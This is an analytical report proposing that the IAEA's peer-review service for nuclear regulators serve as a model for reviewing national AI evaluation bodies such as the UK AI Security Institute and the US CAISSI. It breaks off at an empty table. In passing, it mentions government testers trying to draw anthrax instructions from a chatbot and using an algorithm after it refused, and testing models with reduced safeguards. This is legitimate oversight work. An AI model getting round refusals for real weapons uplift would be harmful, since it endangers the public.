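# The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service as a model for reviewing national AI evaluation bodies

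## What an IRRS mission is and why it is proposed for AI

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is a peer review of the public authorities that regulate nuclear and radiation safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, runs the service for its member states. When a government requests a review, the IAEA assembles a team of mostly senior regulators from other countries. They spend about two weeks with the host's regulators, compare what they find with the IAEA's safety standards, and write a report with recommendations. A follow-up team normally visits within four years to check what the host has done about the recommendations.

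Some governments now have organisations that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities. Ministers and the public may rely on the results, but few people outside those organisations and the AI companies can tell a thorough test from a weak one. Nuclear regulators face a similar difficulty, and one way they address it is to have regulators from other countries review their work. An IRRS for AI would adapt that method to government AI testers.

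### What a nuclear regulator does

An operator runs a facility or activity that could expose people to radiation, such as a power reactor, a hospital radiotherapy machine or a waste store. A separate regulatory body decides who may run these and on what terms, and checks that operators keep to the terms. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) divides this work into five processes: writing regulations and guides, authorising facilities and activities (usually with a licence), reviewing and assessing their safety, inspecting them, and enforcing the rules when an operator breaks them. In many countries several authorities share this work, and "regulatory body" then means all of them together.

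An IRRS mission reviews a country's regulator. The team visits reactors and other sites to see how the regulator deals with the operator. A separate IAEA service, the Operational Safety Review Team, reviews how operators run power plants. A favourable IRRS report is therefore evidence that a country has a competent regulator, but only indirect evidence that its reactors are safe.

### What the IAEA can require

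The IAEA can require little of states on safety. Its statute lets it set safety standards and provide for their application, but it issues no licences and cannot close a reactor. Except in projects the agency assists, its standards bind a state only if the state adopts them. Treaties require more of the countries that join them. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, submit to peer review at regular meetings. The convention had 96 parties by mid-2025, according to the IAEA Director General's annual report, *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

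A government has to ask for an IRRS mission. The agency can only recommend that it consider asking, and enclose a draft proposal. Mikulas Turner of the Slovak nuclear regulator, however, describes hosting a mission every ten years as an obligation for European Union members in the IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*.

The host also decides what to do with the findings. In guidelines for an earlier version of the service, the IAEA (2002) left that decision "entirely with the relevant authorities of the country concerned". It reasoned that a country that designs its own reactors and runs many of them needs a different kind of regulator from a country with a single imported one, and that each state answers for safety on its own territory. The agency concluded that it would be "neither realistic nor proper" to expect an international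 group to pass absolute judgment on a national regulator.

### Safety review and safeguards

The IAEA is better known for safeguards, a separate branch of its work in which inspectors check that a state has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Their right of entry comes from a legal agreement between the state and the agency, and 191 states had such agreements in force at the end of June 2025. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 safeguards inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, whereas IRRS missions have averaged about eight a year.

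Safeguards inspections and IRRS missions also report to different recipients. The Director General addressed the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026) to the agency's Board of Governors and, in parallel, to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An IRRS report goes to the state that asked for the review. Safeguards inspectors also have to consider that a state may be hiding something, while IRRS reviewers start from the host's own written account of its system. The IRRS procedure works only if the host wants to know where it falls short.

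Most calls for an "IAEA for AI" refer to the agency's safeguards work. They propose an international inspectorate to verify what companies or states do with powerful models, and its hardest task would be catching cheats. An IRRS for AI would have the more modest aim of assessing whether a national body does its own job well. It would be no use for catching cheats, but governments could start it without first agreeing on limits for inspectors to verify. Because the existing calls propose a related but different institution, they do not directly support an IRRS for AI. The case for one has to rest on what nuclear regulators and AI testers have in common.

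The IAEA is also not an obvious host for such a review. Its guidelines confine the IRRS to facilities and activities that involve ionising radiation. The AI work listed in its 2025 report concerns the use of AI as a tool within its own field, in nuclear installations, emergency response and the protection of medical patients from radiation.

### The three levels of standards

The reviewers' authority comes from the standards they apply, which the IAEA publishes at three levels. The Safety Fundamentals state the objective of protecting people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionising radiation, and the principles that follow from it. The Safety Requirements use "shall" to state what a country must do to follow those principles. The Safety Guides use "should" to describe how to meet the requirements, and they allow other measures that achieve as much. For example, one principle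 is that a state needs an independent regulatory body, a related requirement is that this body shall inspect what it has authorised, and a guide describes how it should plan and record its inspections.

The difference between "shall" and "should" carries over into the mission report. The team issues a recommendation when the host does not meet a requirement, and a suggestion when the host meets the requirements but could improve by following a guide. The review is based mainly on GSR Part 1, a single volume of 36 requirements on government, law and regulation.

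All member states may attend the committees that work on these texts, and a Commission on Safety Standards endorses each one before publication. A reviewer who criticises a host can therefore cite a passage that the host's government had the chance to dispute, rather than relying only on personal opinion.

### From 1989 to the present

The IRRS grew out of the International Regulatory Review Teams (IRRT), which the IAEA started in 1989 for countries with nuclear installations operating or close to operating. By the end of the 1990s, the teams also covered radiation safety and radioactive waste. An IAEA staff member always led them. The agency also offered other reviews of national regulation that overlapped. According to the IAEA's *IRRS home*, it created a single integrated service in 2006 because of this overlap. A senior regulator from a member state now leads each team, and any country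 can ask for a mission, including one without reactors that uses radiation only in hospitals and industry.

The IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide* counts more than eighty missions between 2006 and 2016, including follow-up visits. By the end of 2024 the total was 149, one fewer than the IAEA had expected. At least six more have taken place since. The IAEA lists missions to Thailand and China and a follow-up in Spain during the first half of 2025 (the Chinese mission ran into July). The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) records a mission to Japan in January and February 2026. Dalton (2026), in *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*, describes a follow-up in Belgium, and *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026), from the Lithuanian nuclear regulator VATESI, covers a mission there in May. That brings the total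 to at least 155, and the true figure is probably higher because this count includes nothing from the second half of 2025.

Some countries have been through the whole process twice, and a third full review may find little new. For these countries, the agency has developed a focused mission, which covers only selected parts of the system.

### How a mission runs

The process has four phases. Preparation begins with a formal request, usually two to three years before the mission. The host compares its own system with the standards, drafts a plan to correct the weaknesses it finds, and sends the self-assessment and the plan to the reviewers at least two months before they travel. During the mission, which lasts 9 to 15 days, a team of typically 12 to 21 experts reads documents, interviews officials and watches regulators at work. In the third phase, the host checks the draft report for factual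 errors and the IAEA issues the final version. The fourth phase is a follow-up mission two to four years after the first, and the IAEA advises countries to have a new full mission every ten years.

China's 2025 mission was relatively large. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*, it lasted 12 days and had a team of 24, with 20 senior experts from 17 countries and four IAEA staff. In Japan, the team finished on 6 February 2026 and the IAEA sent the report three months later, on 6 May. Belgium hosted a mission in 2023 and its follow-up in March 2026, well within the recommended interval.

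### Neither an inspection nor an audit

An IRRT review team compared the host's practice with the standards and with good practice elsewhere, and based its verdict on its members' combined experience. The IAEA's guidelines for the IRRT described a review as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". Inspectors have power over the people they inspect, and a bad finding can lead to an operator losing its licence, but the reviewers had no such power over the host. An auditor marks each item on a fixed list as met or not met, and two competent auditors should reach the same marks. In an IRRT review, a country that reached a high level of safety by an unusual route was not supposed to be criticised for it.

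The same guidelines nevertheless stated that a team "can, and should, be judgmental" when it measured a regulator against the standards. The IRRS has also taken on some features of an audit. The host answers a standard set of questions, each tied to particular requirements, and the IAEA now regards a review of a country's compliance with the standards as a good indication of how effective its regulation is. There is still no pass mark, so readers have to judge from the individual findings whether a regulator is good enough. *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that an IAEA mission in November 2026 concluded that Jordan had a "well-established regulatory framework" and also suggested improvements.

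The absence of penalties is meant to make hosts frank. Frankness matters because the IAEA sees the mission as a peer check on the host's self-assessment. If the host overlooks a weakness or leaves it out, the reviewers' task becomes much harder in the time they have. This concern is more than theoretical, since Japan hosted a mission in 2007, less than four years before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

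### The same question about AI testers

An AI evaluation body, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, is a government organisation that tests advanced AI models or assesses their risks, with or without regulatory powers. The company that develops a model is roughly equivalent to the nuclear operator, but the evaluation body is only partly equivalent to the nuclear regulator. It may have no power to license or punish anyone, and it may have access to a model only because the developer has agreed to share it. It produces judgements, for instance that a model would give a novice little help in making a weapon.

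Someone needs to check that the people behind such a judgement are competent and independent. Competence matters because a reassuring result may mean that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A national audit office can examine the evaluation body's budget and procedures, but it is unlikely to have staff who can judge the quality of the test. Developers have such staff, but they also have a commercial interest in the result. Independence needs checking too, because a body that relies on companies for access, or reports to a ministry charged with promoting the AI industry, has reasons to avoid unwelcome conclusions even if its staff are excellent.

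The main argument for borrowing the IRRS method is that AI testers from other countries have done the same work as the body under review and have no product to sell. IRRS reviewers are in the same position when they review a foreign regulator. The argument is weaker for AI because there are few evaluation bodies and they may work closely together, so a reviewer could easily be judging methods that he or she helped to design.

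The IRRS schedule would also be hard to apply to AI. A host applies two or three years ahead and may not have another full mission for a decade, which suits an industry whose plants run for forty years or more. AI models and the methods for testing them can change several times between the request and the team's arrival. An AI version would need a much shorter cycle, and reviewers would probably learn more from how a body keeps its tests up to date than from the tests in use during the review.

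The IRRS also reviews a country's whole regulatory system, whereas an AI evaluation body is often a single organisation with a narrow task. There is one precedent for reviewing an organisation by itself. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024) reports that a team examined the IAEA's internal regulator for radiation safety in the autumn of 2024. The IAEA describes this as the first mission to an organisation instead of a state. Reviewers could likewise examine an AI evaluation body by itself, or they could follow normal IRRS practice and include the ministries and regulators that act on its results.

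## Deciding which organisations to review

An IRRS mission reviews every public authority that has a part in regulating radiation safety, so the host cannot put forward only its strongest one. The IAEA's guidelines base the scope on the functions in GSR Part 1, and the review covers any agency legally responsible for one of them. The host and the IAEA confirm the list of agencies at a preparatory meeting.

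For AI, the choice of organisations would largely determine which weaknesses a review could find. The organisation that runs a test usually has no authority to act on the result. Another organisation may have that authority, but a review of the testers alone would not cover it.

### What a full-scope mission covers

The IAEA reserves the name IRRS for missions that cover ten core modules and a set of policy discussions. Modules 1 to 4 cover what the government must provide, how the country cooperates with others, and how the regulatory body organises itself and manages its work. Modules 5 to 9 each cover one of the five regulatory processes. Reviewers assess each process across every type of facility and activity in the country, so a regulator that inspects reactors well but hospitals badly should receive a finding on inspection. Module 10 covers the regulator's part in preparing for emergencies,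 mainly its checks on operators' plans. A separate IAEA service reviews the rest of a country's emergency arrangements.

Two more modules lie outside the core. Module 11, which is optional, covers the points where safety and security measures could interfere with each other. Module 12 is for countries preparing their first nuclear power plants.

In the policy discussions, senior officials from the host and the team talk through problems that may have no settled answer, such as how much to publish when some data are confidential. The host proposes the topics, and the IAEA may add others. If a topic corresponds to a safety standard, the discussion can lead to a recommendation, as any other part of the review can.

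A host must formally notify the IAEA of anything it wants to leave out of the review. It can ask to exclude an agency, a type of facility or a type of radiation exposure, and the IAEA can then offer a limited-scope mission. Minor omissions, such as a low-risk activity, do not change the mission's status. The guidelines do not let a host drop a core module, so a country with weak enforcement cannot ask for an IRRS mission that leaves out enforcement.

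### Fifteen regulators in one country

The United Kingdom's 2019 mission shows how many organisations this rule can add to a review. None of the UK's three earlier IRRS missions covered both nuclear and radiation safety in full. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019), the fourth covered fifteen regulatory bodies. The business ministry requested the mission, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates the country's nuclear sites, hosted it.

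The team leader, Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator, praised ONR's framework as one that other countries could copy. Several of the team's recommendations and suggestions went to other parts of the system. The team wanted the government to publish a single statement of its safety policy and strategy. It advised several authorities to develop long-term inspection programmes, and several to match their staffing plans to their radiation safety duties. The team's summary did not name these authorities, and ONR may have been among them, but reviewers looking at ONR alone would have had no reason to examine inspection planning elsewhere. The advice on national policy was for ministers to carry out.

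Covering so many bodies limited the depth of the review. The team had 18 regulators and three IAEA staff for 11 days, or fewer than one and a half people for each body. A team of that size can establish whether an authority has an inspection programme, but it cannot repeat much of the authority's technical work. The trade-off between breadth and depth would be sharper in AI, where outsiders find the technical quality of the tests hardest to judge.

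### National AI bodies in late 2026

The first AI safety institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, were technical government organisations with no regulatory powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, describes testing as the centre of their work, supported by research, standards and cooperation with other governments and industry. In Japan and the US, the work on standards meant developing testing procedures that the institutes could not compel developers to use. Some analysts worried that the institutes' close relations with industry could affect their impartiality.

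The UK announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that only governments could run tests requiring very sensitive national-security knowledge. The institute is part of the science and technology ministry and has no statute of its own. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom come from AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused.

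The institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that some companies said they chose to work with the institute because its work was the best available. This is evidence of competence, but it also means the companies can choose who evaluates their models. Staff links to government and developers also need attention. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser and used to lead a team at OpenAI. Reviewers would want to know who takes part in decisions about a former employer's models.

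The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Its access depends on agreements with developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

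By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, which let testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The centre builds some of its tests with an outside company, Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one set of 600 chemistry questions, which Scale AI ran on about 30 models. A review of the centre would therefore have to consider the quality of its partners' work as well as its own.

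The European Union divides the supervision of AI between its own institutions and national authorities. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the AI Office in the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information from developers, test their models, require them to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most products and services that use AI. Other national authorities oversee the organisations that certify some of these products before sale.

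In its 2024 comparison, CFG found that the AI Office was the only member of the international network with regulatory powers. The office began with €46.5 million from existing budgets, and more than 100 days after its launch it still had no head for its AI safety unit. CFG also questioned whether developers would trust a tester that enforces the law against them. Nuclear regulators routinely combine assessment with enforcement, so the combination is not a defect in itself, but reviewers would need to check whether companies withhold information from the testers for fear of enforcement.

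The AI Act also contains a rough equivalent of one part of an IRRS self-assessment. Article 70 requires each member state to report to the Commission every two years on the money and staff of its national authorities, including whether these are adequate. The first reports were due in August 2025. The Commission passes the information to a board of member-state representatives, which discusses it and may make recommendations. However, Article 70 does not provide for on-site checks of the reports, and the reporting duty does not cover the AI Office.

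Other countries added testing to existing organisations. Japan's institute belongs to the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency and began in 2024 with work on how to design and run evaluations. Singapore gave the task to its Digital Trust Centre, which had received S$50 million in 2022. By 2024 the centre had tested one advanced model by trying to make it fail. CFG noted that the centre must balance safety against the promotion of AI because its remit is wider. IRRS reviewers would examine that arrangement closely, because Module 1 calls for a proper separation between regulating a technology and promoting it.

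Many of these organisations also work together through a network that governments agreed in Seoul in 2024 to create. Ten members took part in its first meeting, in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare evaluation methods and have run joint tests. Membership is a poor guide to what a review should cover, because the EU's member can enforce a law but the British and American members cannot, and most of the authorities that might act on a test result are not members.

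### Sorting the modules

Only some of the modules would apply to a body that tests but does not regulate. The table sorts them by whose work they would examine in an AI review. The numbers show which of the 36 requirements of GSR Part 1 the IAEA assigns to each module. The last column is a proposal.

| Module | Subject | Requirements | Whose work it would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy, law, independence and national competence | 1–7, 9–11, 13 | Government as a whole |
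| 2 | International obligations; sharing experience | 14; 15 | Government; testing body |
| 3 | Organisation, independence in practice, staff and outside relations | 16–18, 20–22, 35–36 | Testing body |
| 4 | Management system | 19 | Testing body |
| 5 | Authorisation | 23–24 | Regulator only |
| 6 | Review and assessment | 25–26 | Testing body, with changes |
| 7 | Inspection | 27–29 | Regulator only |
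| 8 | Enforcement | 30–31 | Regulator only |
| 9 | Regulations and guides | 32–34 | Regulator only |
| 10 | Emergency preparedness | 8 | Regulator only |
| 11 (optional) | Interfaces with security | 12 | Government as a whole |

Sorted this way, 12 of the 36 requirements apply to a testing body, 11 only to a regulator and 13 to the government. A review of the testing body alone would leave out about two-thirds of what an IRRS examines. This is a rough estimate, because the requirements are not equally important.

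Module 6 comes closest to what AI testers do, although it needs adapting. A nuclear applicant submits a safety case, a documented argument that its plant is safe, and the regulator judges it against criteria the applicant has seen. An AI testing body generally runs its own tests and reports what it finds. Reviewers could still ask whether the testing body set its criteria beforehand, had enough accurate information to support its conclusions, and put more effort into riskier models.

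An AI evaluation body that only runs tests resembles the technical support organisations that analyse safety questions for nuclear regulators. An IRRS team considers such an organisation mainly by examining the regulator that uses it, for instance by asking whether the regulator questions the advice it receives. Many AI testing bodies have no such regulator, so a team applying IRRS rules literally might conclude that there was no regulatory body to review.

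It would then have to decide what to do with the 11 regulator-only requirements. Marking them all as unmet would repeat the same finding 11 times, that the country has not chosen to regulate, which its government already knows. Leaving them out could make a country without a regulator look better than one with a mediocre regulator.

Module 12 suggests an option between the two. When a country is planning its first nuclear plant, reviewers use a safety guide that lists about 200 actions in three phases, covering areas such as law, funding, staff and research. The host chooses which phase to have reviewed, and a review of phase 2 also covers phase 1. Reviewers of AI regulation could likewise check what a government has done to get ready to regulate, such as training inspectors or preparing legal powers. But the IAEA expects a country to have its regulatory framework almost complete by the time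 it is building a plant, whereas AI companies have already released models in countries whose governments have not decided whether they want a regulator. A readiness review should therefore also state who, if anyone, controls the risk in the meantime.

### A worked example: the United States

Two federal organisations have central roles in testing: CAISSI, which evaluates models under its agreements with developers, and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, instructs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".

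Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The administration settled the framework's details in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not published them.

No federal authority regulates the release of advanced models under this framework. Section 3(c) of the order bars reading its testing provisions as authorising compulsory licensing or approval before release. Some states have gone further. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), which also notes that a draft federal law would temporarily override certain state laws on AI. A review of American regulation would have to include the state authorities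 concerned, much as the British mission included regulators other than ONR.

Developers decide whether to release their models. If CAISSI or the NSA found a dangerous capability, they could warn the company and other officials, but the order gives them no power to hold the model back. On present evidence, a newer White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, doesn't have that power either. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the October announcement of the force did not specify its authority, and that nothing published so far gives it a role in enforcing the voluntary safety pledge that six companies had signed at the White House days earlier.

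Foreign reviewers would have plenty to examine even if they looked only at CAISSI. According to the Associated Press, the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to alter or withhold findings that the industry dislikes, while others expect it to bring the centre more attention and money. Reviewers could interview the staff and compare draft reports with final ones to see which view the evidence better supports.

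Reviewers who examined only CAISI would have trouble addressing the cause. GSR Part 1 covers independence in two places. Requirement 4 makes the government responsible for securing the regulatory body's independence, and Requirement 17 covers how the body preserves it in its daily work. The reviewers could apply an equivalent of Requirement 17 to CAISI. But they could not interview the White House officials who receive the reports, and their recommendation to stop the practice would go to the organisation least able to carry it out. A recommendation about the budget would have the same problem, because Congress controls it.

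The reviewers would also miss the NSA's decision about which models need special handling. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert could catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, because they have the staff and facilities for secret work and take no money from AI developers. However, those centres work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

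The US would be unlikely to show foreign peer reviewers a classified test of cyberattack capabilities. Following the IRRS rule on exclusions, it could formally ask to leave the NSA's process out, and the reviewers could proceed on condition that they called the result a limited-scope review and named the excluded agency and function in their report. CAISI could not make this arrangement on the NSA's behalf or bind state authorities in New York or California, so the request would have to come from the White House, and the states would have to consent separately.

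A review of CAISI alone would be quicker to arrange, and testers from other countries would be well qualified to judge its methods. It could be a sensible first step if the report were titled with the centre's name instead of the country's and listed who performs each function the team did not examine. Otherwise, readers might take a favourable verdict on CAISI's tests to mean that someone in the American system could keep a dangerous model off the market.

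## Choosing the standard to review against

Reviewers need a written standard to compare the host against. For nuclear regulators that standard is mainly GSR Part 1, which the IAEA's member states agreed on and any host can study years before a mission. AI evaluation bodies appear to have no equivalent as of October 2026. Existing documents cover parts of the subject, such as test methods or the impartiality of laboratories, so anyone designing an AI review would have to borrow from them and write the rest.

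### How GSR Part 1 works as a yardstick

GSR Part 1, the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), is only 42 pages long. Requirements 1 to 13 set out the government's duties, including adopting a national safety policy, passing laws, establishing an independent regulator and making sure the country has enough trained specialists. Requirements 14 and 15 concern international cooperation. Requirements 16 to 36 cover the regulatory body, from its organisation and staff to licensing, inspection, enforcement and communication with the public.

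Each requirement opens with a general statement of who shall do what, so the host can see which institution has to act on a recommendation. Numbered paragraphs usually add detail.

The requirements contain few numbers and don't specify, for example, how many inspectors a country needs for each reactor. Under the IAEA's guidelines, a regulator can satisfy GSR Part 1 either by prescribing in detail how operators must run a plant or by setting safety goals and letting operators decide how to meet them. Reviewers have to judge what is sufficient for the country they are reviewing. They also use other volumes of Safety Requirements, mainly GSR Part 2 on leadership and management and GSR Part 3 on radiation protection.

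### What a reviewer can check under four requirements

Under Requirement 4, the government must ensure that the regulatory body is effectively independent when it makes safety decisions and functionally separate from organisations whose duties or interests could unduly influence it. The regulator may still be part of government, but it must have enough authority, staff and money, be free from political and economic pressure, and employ people who have no personal interest in the facilities they regulate.

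Reviewers can begin by checking which minister the law allows to give the regulator instructions, dismiss its head or cut its budget. The word "effectively" means a good law is not enough. Reviewers can also look for a decision that cost an operator a lot of money, such as an order to shut down a reactor, and find out whether anyone tried to stop it. If a regulator has never made such a decision, reviewers should ask why.

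Requirement 18 obliges the regulatory body to employ enough competent staff for the number and nature of the facilities it regulates. It must have a plan that sets out how many people it needs, what skills they need, and how it will replace experts who leave. Reviewers can compare the plan with the posts filled and look for inspections that were delayed because nobody was free to do them. They can also ask who would take over if the only specialist in a subject retired, which total staff numbers would not show.

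Requirement 25 obliges the regulatory body to review and assess safety information from the operator, its own work and other sources to determine whether a facility complies with the rules and the terms of its licence. It must do this before granting the licence and again during the life of the facility, and Requirement 26 adds that the effort must match the risk. A reviewer can pick one finished licensing decision and read the file from application to approval. The file should show the criteria, the regulator's questions, the operator's answers and the reasons for the decision. A file that holds only the operator's analysis and an approval suggests that the regulator took the analysis on trust.

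Requirement 15, on sharing experience, obliges the regulatory body to arrange for analysis of what has gone wrong at facilities and in regulation, including in other countries, and to see that operators, other authorities and the regulator itself use the lessons. A reviewer can check this by choosing a known accident abroad. The regulator should be able to show who studied it, what operators were told, and what changed in the regulator's rules or inspections.

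### How states agree the text, and how long it takes

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) lists 14 steps for making a standard. An IAEA officer first writes a proposal that explains why the text is needed and what it will cover. Committees with members from national authorities examine the proposal, and the Commission on Safety Standards must approve it before drafting begins. IAEA staff and outside experts then write a draft, which the committees also examine.

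The draft next goes to all member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. The IAEA expects each state to consult interested organisations at home and send one combined set of comments. The responsible officer lists every comment and how the IAEA resolved it. If a state and an observer organisation disagree, the state's comment takes precedence. The committees check that the new draft deals properly with the comments, and the Commission endorses it. For Safety Requirements, the Board of Governors makes the final decision before publication.

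The manual's minimum times for the first 11 steps add up to between 23 and 35 months, before editing, endorsement, approval and publication. Real revisions can take longer. WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2): Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025), from an industry association for nuclear transport, describes one that formally began in November 2021 and ended with publication in December 2025. Some texts also go many years before a revision begins. The emergency requirements, GSR Part 7, date from 2015, and IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes revising them.

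Slow revision has an advantage for nuclear safety, because states copy parts of the standards into national law and would not want to amend those laws every year. The IAEA (2025) nevertheless calls for a faster and more flexible process in its long-term plan for the standards. It wants to decide when to revise a standard based on the safety significance of a change or how fast the subject is moving, and no longer on the age of the text. It also proposes to collect recurring problems from IRRS missions and use them when revising standards. An AI version could do the same from the start, since reviewers would probably learn as much about the criteria as about the hosts from the first few reviews.

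### What exists for AI in late 2026

Governments have agreed some guidance on how to test AI models, but that is different from agreeing what a testing body should be like. The closest text to an international standard is NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members discussed the subject in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026, NIST (2026) called the consensus from that meeting preliminary, and MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported agreement on principles that included reproducibility and transparency. The network completed the guidance by July, about seven months after the meeting. Even at the minimum times in its manual, the IAEA would need that long just to approve the proposal for a standard, before drafting began.

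The guidance is for third-party evaluators, which test models they did not develop. They should first define what they want to measure and why, then choose existing tests that measure it. The longest part covers elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. A badly worded prompt or a low reasoning setting can make a capable model look weak. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to try different prompts and settings, to record each change and its effect, and to use separate questions for this tuning and for the final score. Evaluators should also keep full logs, note the exact model version and whether its safeguards were on, and check any automatic grading against human judgement.

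The guidance covers only automated tests of language models, in which software marks the answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents (AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks), expert assessment, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also excludes measurements of how a model tends to behave, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It does not cover the work of the British experts who tried to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. It has no rules on the evaluator's independence, staffing or conflicts of interest. A reviewer could use it as a partial equivalent of a Safety Guide, but it could not replace GSR Part 1.

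More guidance is coming, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives agent testing as the network's next priority. Individual members have published their own views on open questions. The French institute, for example, advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision that a test will inform. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much research has concentrated on models, whereas people use applications built on them. These papers are useful to a reviewer, but the whole network has not agreed to them.

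Laboratory standards cover much of what the network left out. ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, is the general international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and national accreditation bodies use it to assess laboratories in many fields. It requires a laboratory to keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including threats from its ownership, funding and staff relationships, and to show how it removes or reduces them. The laboratory must define the competence each task requires and authorise particular people to do it. It must validate any method it develops, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under nearly the same conditions. It must also check its results against those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist.

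An AI evaluation body could adopt most of this with little change, though traceability would be harder. A laboratory that weighs something can link its result to the kilogram through a chain of calibrations, but there is no such reference for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to use agreed methods where physical units cannot serve, but AI testers have few agreed methods. Accreditation also covers only listed activities, so an institute could be accredited for a multiple-choice chemistry test and not for its work on cyberattacks. And because the standard applies to the laboratory, it places no requirements on a government that underfunds its testers or presses them to change a result.

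ISO/IEC 17020 is the standard for inspection bodies, which examine a product, process or installation and decide whether it meets requirements. It suits AI evaluation in that it allows for professional judgement as well as measurement. Its 2012 edition also classifies inspection bodies by their independence. Type A bodies must be independent of everyone with an interest in the result and may not design or supply the kind of item they inspect. Type C bodies may belong to an organisation that designs or supplies such items, if they keep that work separate from inspection. Reviewers could use a similar distinction for testers that build their tests with a commercial partner. However, inspectors need requirements to inspect against, so a tester can describe a model but cannot pass or fail it if the government has set no limit on dangerous capabilities.

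The AI Act contains the closest legal match to Requirements 4 and 18. Under Article 70, as adopted in 2024, the national authorities that supervise AI must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Member states must give them adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough permanently available people who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and risks to health and safety. The states must reassess these needs every year. Article 31 requires the organisations that certify some AI products to be independent of the companies whose systems they assess, and bars them from selling those companies advice.

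These provisions bind only the European Union's members and concern authorities that enforce product law. Article 70 does not apply to the AI Office, and it does not detail how to run a test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has some of that detail, but it is for developers. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show both internal validity (the result is sound within the test and does not come from faults in the method) and external validity (the result also holds outside the test).

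A review text could take its rules on impartiality and records from ISO/IEC 17025, its rules on staff from Article 70, and its questions about method from the network's guidance. The biggest gap would be the government's duties towards a testing body that is not a regulator. GSR Part 1 covers such duties for nuclear safety, but none of the other documents covers them for AI.

### Draft criteria for an AI evaluation body

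The table adapts the four nuclear requirements to a body that tests AI models. The drafts are an original illustration, and no government or standards organisation has adopted them.

| Nuclear requirement | Draft criterion | Evidence that the body meets it | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
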